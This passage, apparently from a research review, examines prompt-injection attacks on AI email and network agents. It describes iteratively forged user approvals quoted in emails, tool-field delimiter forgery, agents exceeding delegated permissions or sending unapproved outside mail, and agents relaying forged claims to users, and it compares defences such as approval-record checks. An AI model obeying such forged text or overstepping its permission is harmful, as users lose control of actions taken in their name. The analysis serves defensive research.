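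### A loop that forges the user's own words

The second experiment let the attacker revise its emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model and could see the assistant's standing instructions. After each attempt, a third model scored the assistant's response and advised the attacker. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email that the user had not authorised. The emails from the first experiment had worked in 0.67% of cases. This process succeeded in 96.7%, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4%.

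In Michelle's case, the assistant first reported the compliance colleague's supposed clearance as an unverified claim and did not reply. The attacker then put the claim in a forged earlier message from Michelle, quoted below the new email. The assistant took the quotation for Michelle's own words and offered to send the reply. A second forgery described her permission more broadly, but the assistant decided that it did not cover a formal audit record. The third named this kind of request specifically, and the assistant sent the confirmation.

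The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

These figures come from a test that gave the assistant few ways to catch the forgery. Its standing instructions told it to send mail directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. When it offered to send the reply instead of sending it, Michelle could have pointed out that she never wrote the quoted message. The assistant also had no way to check her sent mail, where a genuine message would normally be. The replies were routine, so the success rate is weak evidence about requests involving payments or passwords.

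Letting the model ask the user does not help if the model decides it doesn't need to. In a variant of the test, the standing instructions told the assistant to check with the user when in doubt. The attacker was not supposed to forge approvals and had to rely on arguments, such as that the user was unreachable and would lose a speaking slot. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% figure as illustrative, because the attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed.

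### Permissions that spread without an attacker

Agents also misjudged genuine approvals. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. For example, a colleague allowed to request financial reports asked the agent to approve an expense. Some runs included one to ten earlier requests that the agent had handled properly, which gave it a better idea of the permission's scope.

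In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained two requests, one for an internal task that the user had authorised and one for a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. The agent had to identify outsiders from their email addresses. In half of the test conditions, the user had also said that outside messages needed their approval.

| Model | Out-of-scope request carried out, no history | The same, with history | Unapproved outside message sent, no stated limit | The same, with a stated limit |
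|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | Not tested | 65% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

History did not make the agents more reluctant to do permitted work. They completed it more than 90% of the time with or without history. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could use them to make a later request look normal.

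Ordinary code can solve the problem in the last two columns. A monitor can compare a recipient's domain with the company's own and hold any outside message for approval, which would keep GPT-5.2's remaining 12% from being sent.

### Checking the approval in a separate record

The impossibility argument no longer applies if the agent can verify the approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, since a trusted verifier gives the agent different observations for real and forged approvals. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on agents that diagnose faults in computer networks and can change the network's configuration. The attacker could write anything in the tickets, logs and chat messages the agent read, including a forged approval from a manager, but could not edit the separate record of genuine approvals.

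Before any configuration change, a short program compared the agent's proposed call with that record. It required an approved request with a reference number, the right tool, device and change, and a time within the agreed maintenance window. The researchers tested three small open models on 80 attack scenarios and 10 genuine approved changes.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Genuine approved changes carried out |
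|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Second model call that reviews the action without seeing the attacker's text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0 of 240 | 100% |

The zero follows almost directly from the design, because no attack had a matching entry in the record. The last column is more informative because it shows that the blanket block refused every genuine change, while the record check allowed all of them. That column covers only ten scenarios, and the tools were simulations that the agent called once. Shayoni and colleagues also state that the check fails if an attacker can alter the record.

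Network teams already keep such records, but most people do not write one for their email. Users often delegate casually. Michelle might tell her assistant to deal with the HR messages, and someone would have to turn that into an entry with a sender, an action and a limit. If the entry is too narrow, the assistant refuses wanted replies, and if it is too broad, an attacker can write a request that fits it. It is also hard to write down the norms behind these entries. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), laws do not always match the norms people live by, and one user's preferences may not reflect a group's shared norms.

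### Why the model should not do the checking

Putting trusted information in the model's prompt is not enough. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which the agent software attaches the sender's identity to each message and marks quoted or forwarded text as untrusted. This directly addresses the forged quotation in Michelle's case. But the model still has to follow the marks, so they reduce the risk without eliminating it.

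*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can forge such information. A mail tool returns each message as a set of fields, with punctuation separating the sender from the body. An attacker can imitate this punctuation in the body, so the model reads part of the body as a second email from someone the user trusts. The imitation need not be exact. On data in JSON, a common format for tool results, the attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time across six models. Adding an unpredictable suffix to the field names reduced this to at most 3.0%.

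A program that reads the sender field from the mail server's own data does not make this mistake, because it follows the format's exact rules. The check in *NetInjectBench* worked for the same reason, since it used the record directly rather than relying on the model's description of it.

A system that asks a person for approval must also take into account where the information on the screen comes from. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on three coding agents, the user had to approve each command, but the agent repeated in its explanation the forged claim that a project maintainer had recommended the command, so the user had little reason to refuse.

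### What the argument means for system-level defences

A filter has to judge whether an approval is plausible, so a better forgery can defeat it. System-level defences such as CaMeL and FIDES can ignore plausibility because they treat text from an email as untrusted even if it appears to quote the user. A policy written from the user's request, as in Progent, would probably also do well on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails. The user authorised a reply in every harmless version but did not ask for one in any attack version, so the request alone separates them.

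That protection is weaker when the user's request leaves room for the attacker. For example, a user may tell the assistant to handle meeting confirmations, and an email may then ask it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. The user's request covers that email whether the client is real or invented. Choi and colleagues conclude that a plan fixed in advance and the two-model pattern do not stop forged data, because the agent carries out the planned steps with the attacker's values. Sandboxing and label tracking can stop it, but only with fine-grained policies that, for example, treat an email's sender and body differently.

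Strict policies then block legitimate actions, as when CaMeL refuses to use Bob's real address because of its source. *APEX* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for defences that fix the agent's steps in advance. They must either refuse legitimate departures from the plan or judge them using context that the attacker may have shaped.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on tasks that allow the agent to act on what it reads. None combined trustworthiness, a high task completion rate and low delay. Many had looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed outside information that the tasks in those benchmarks did not need.

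Defenders of system-level designs reply that the agent can ask the user to endorse the action, as CaMeL and RTBAS do. The impossibility argument then no longer applies, since the user can supply the missing fact, but the problem of tired or deceived users returns. Narisetty and colleagues add that there is no principled account of which tasks of this kind can be secured. *ARGUS* (2026) proposes auditing the agent's decision before any action that changes something, but the auditor must still decide which evidence to trust.

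Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend a layered design, in which the model judges the context and a separate system verifies the claims. They therefore disagree with the defenders mostly about how many useful tasks depend on claims that no record can confirm. The benchmarks do not settle this, because few AgentDojo tasks require replanning, all AgentDyn tasks do, and neither set is a sample of what people ask their assistants to do.
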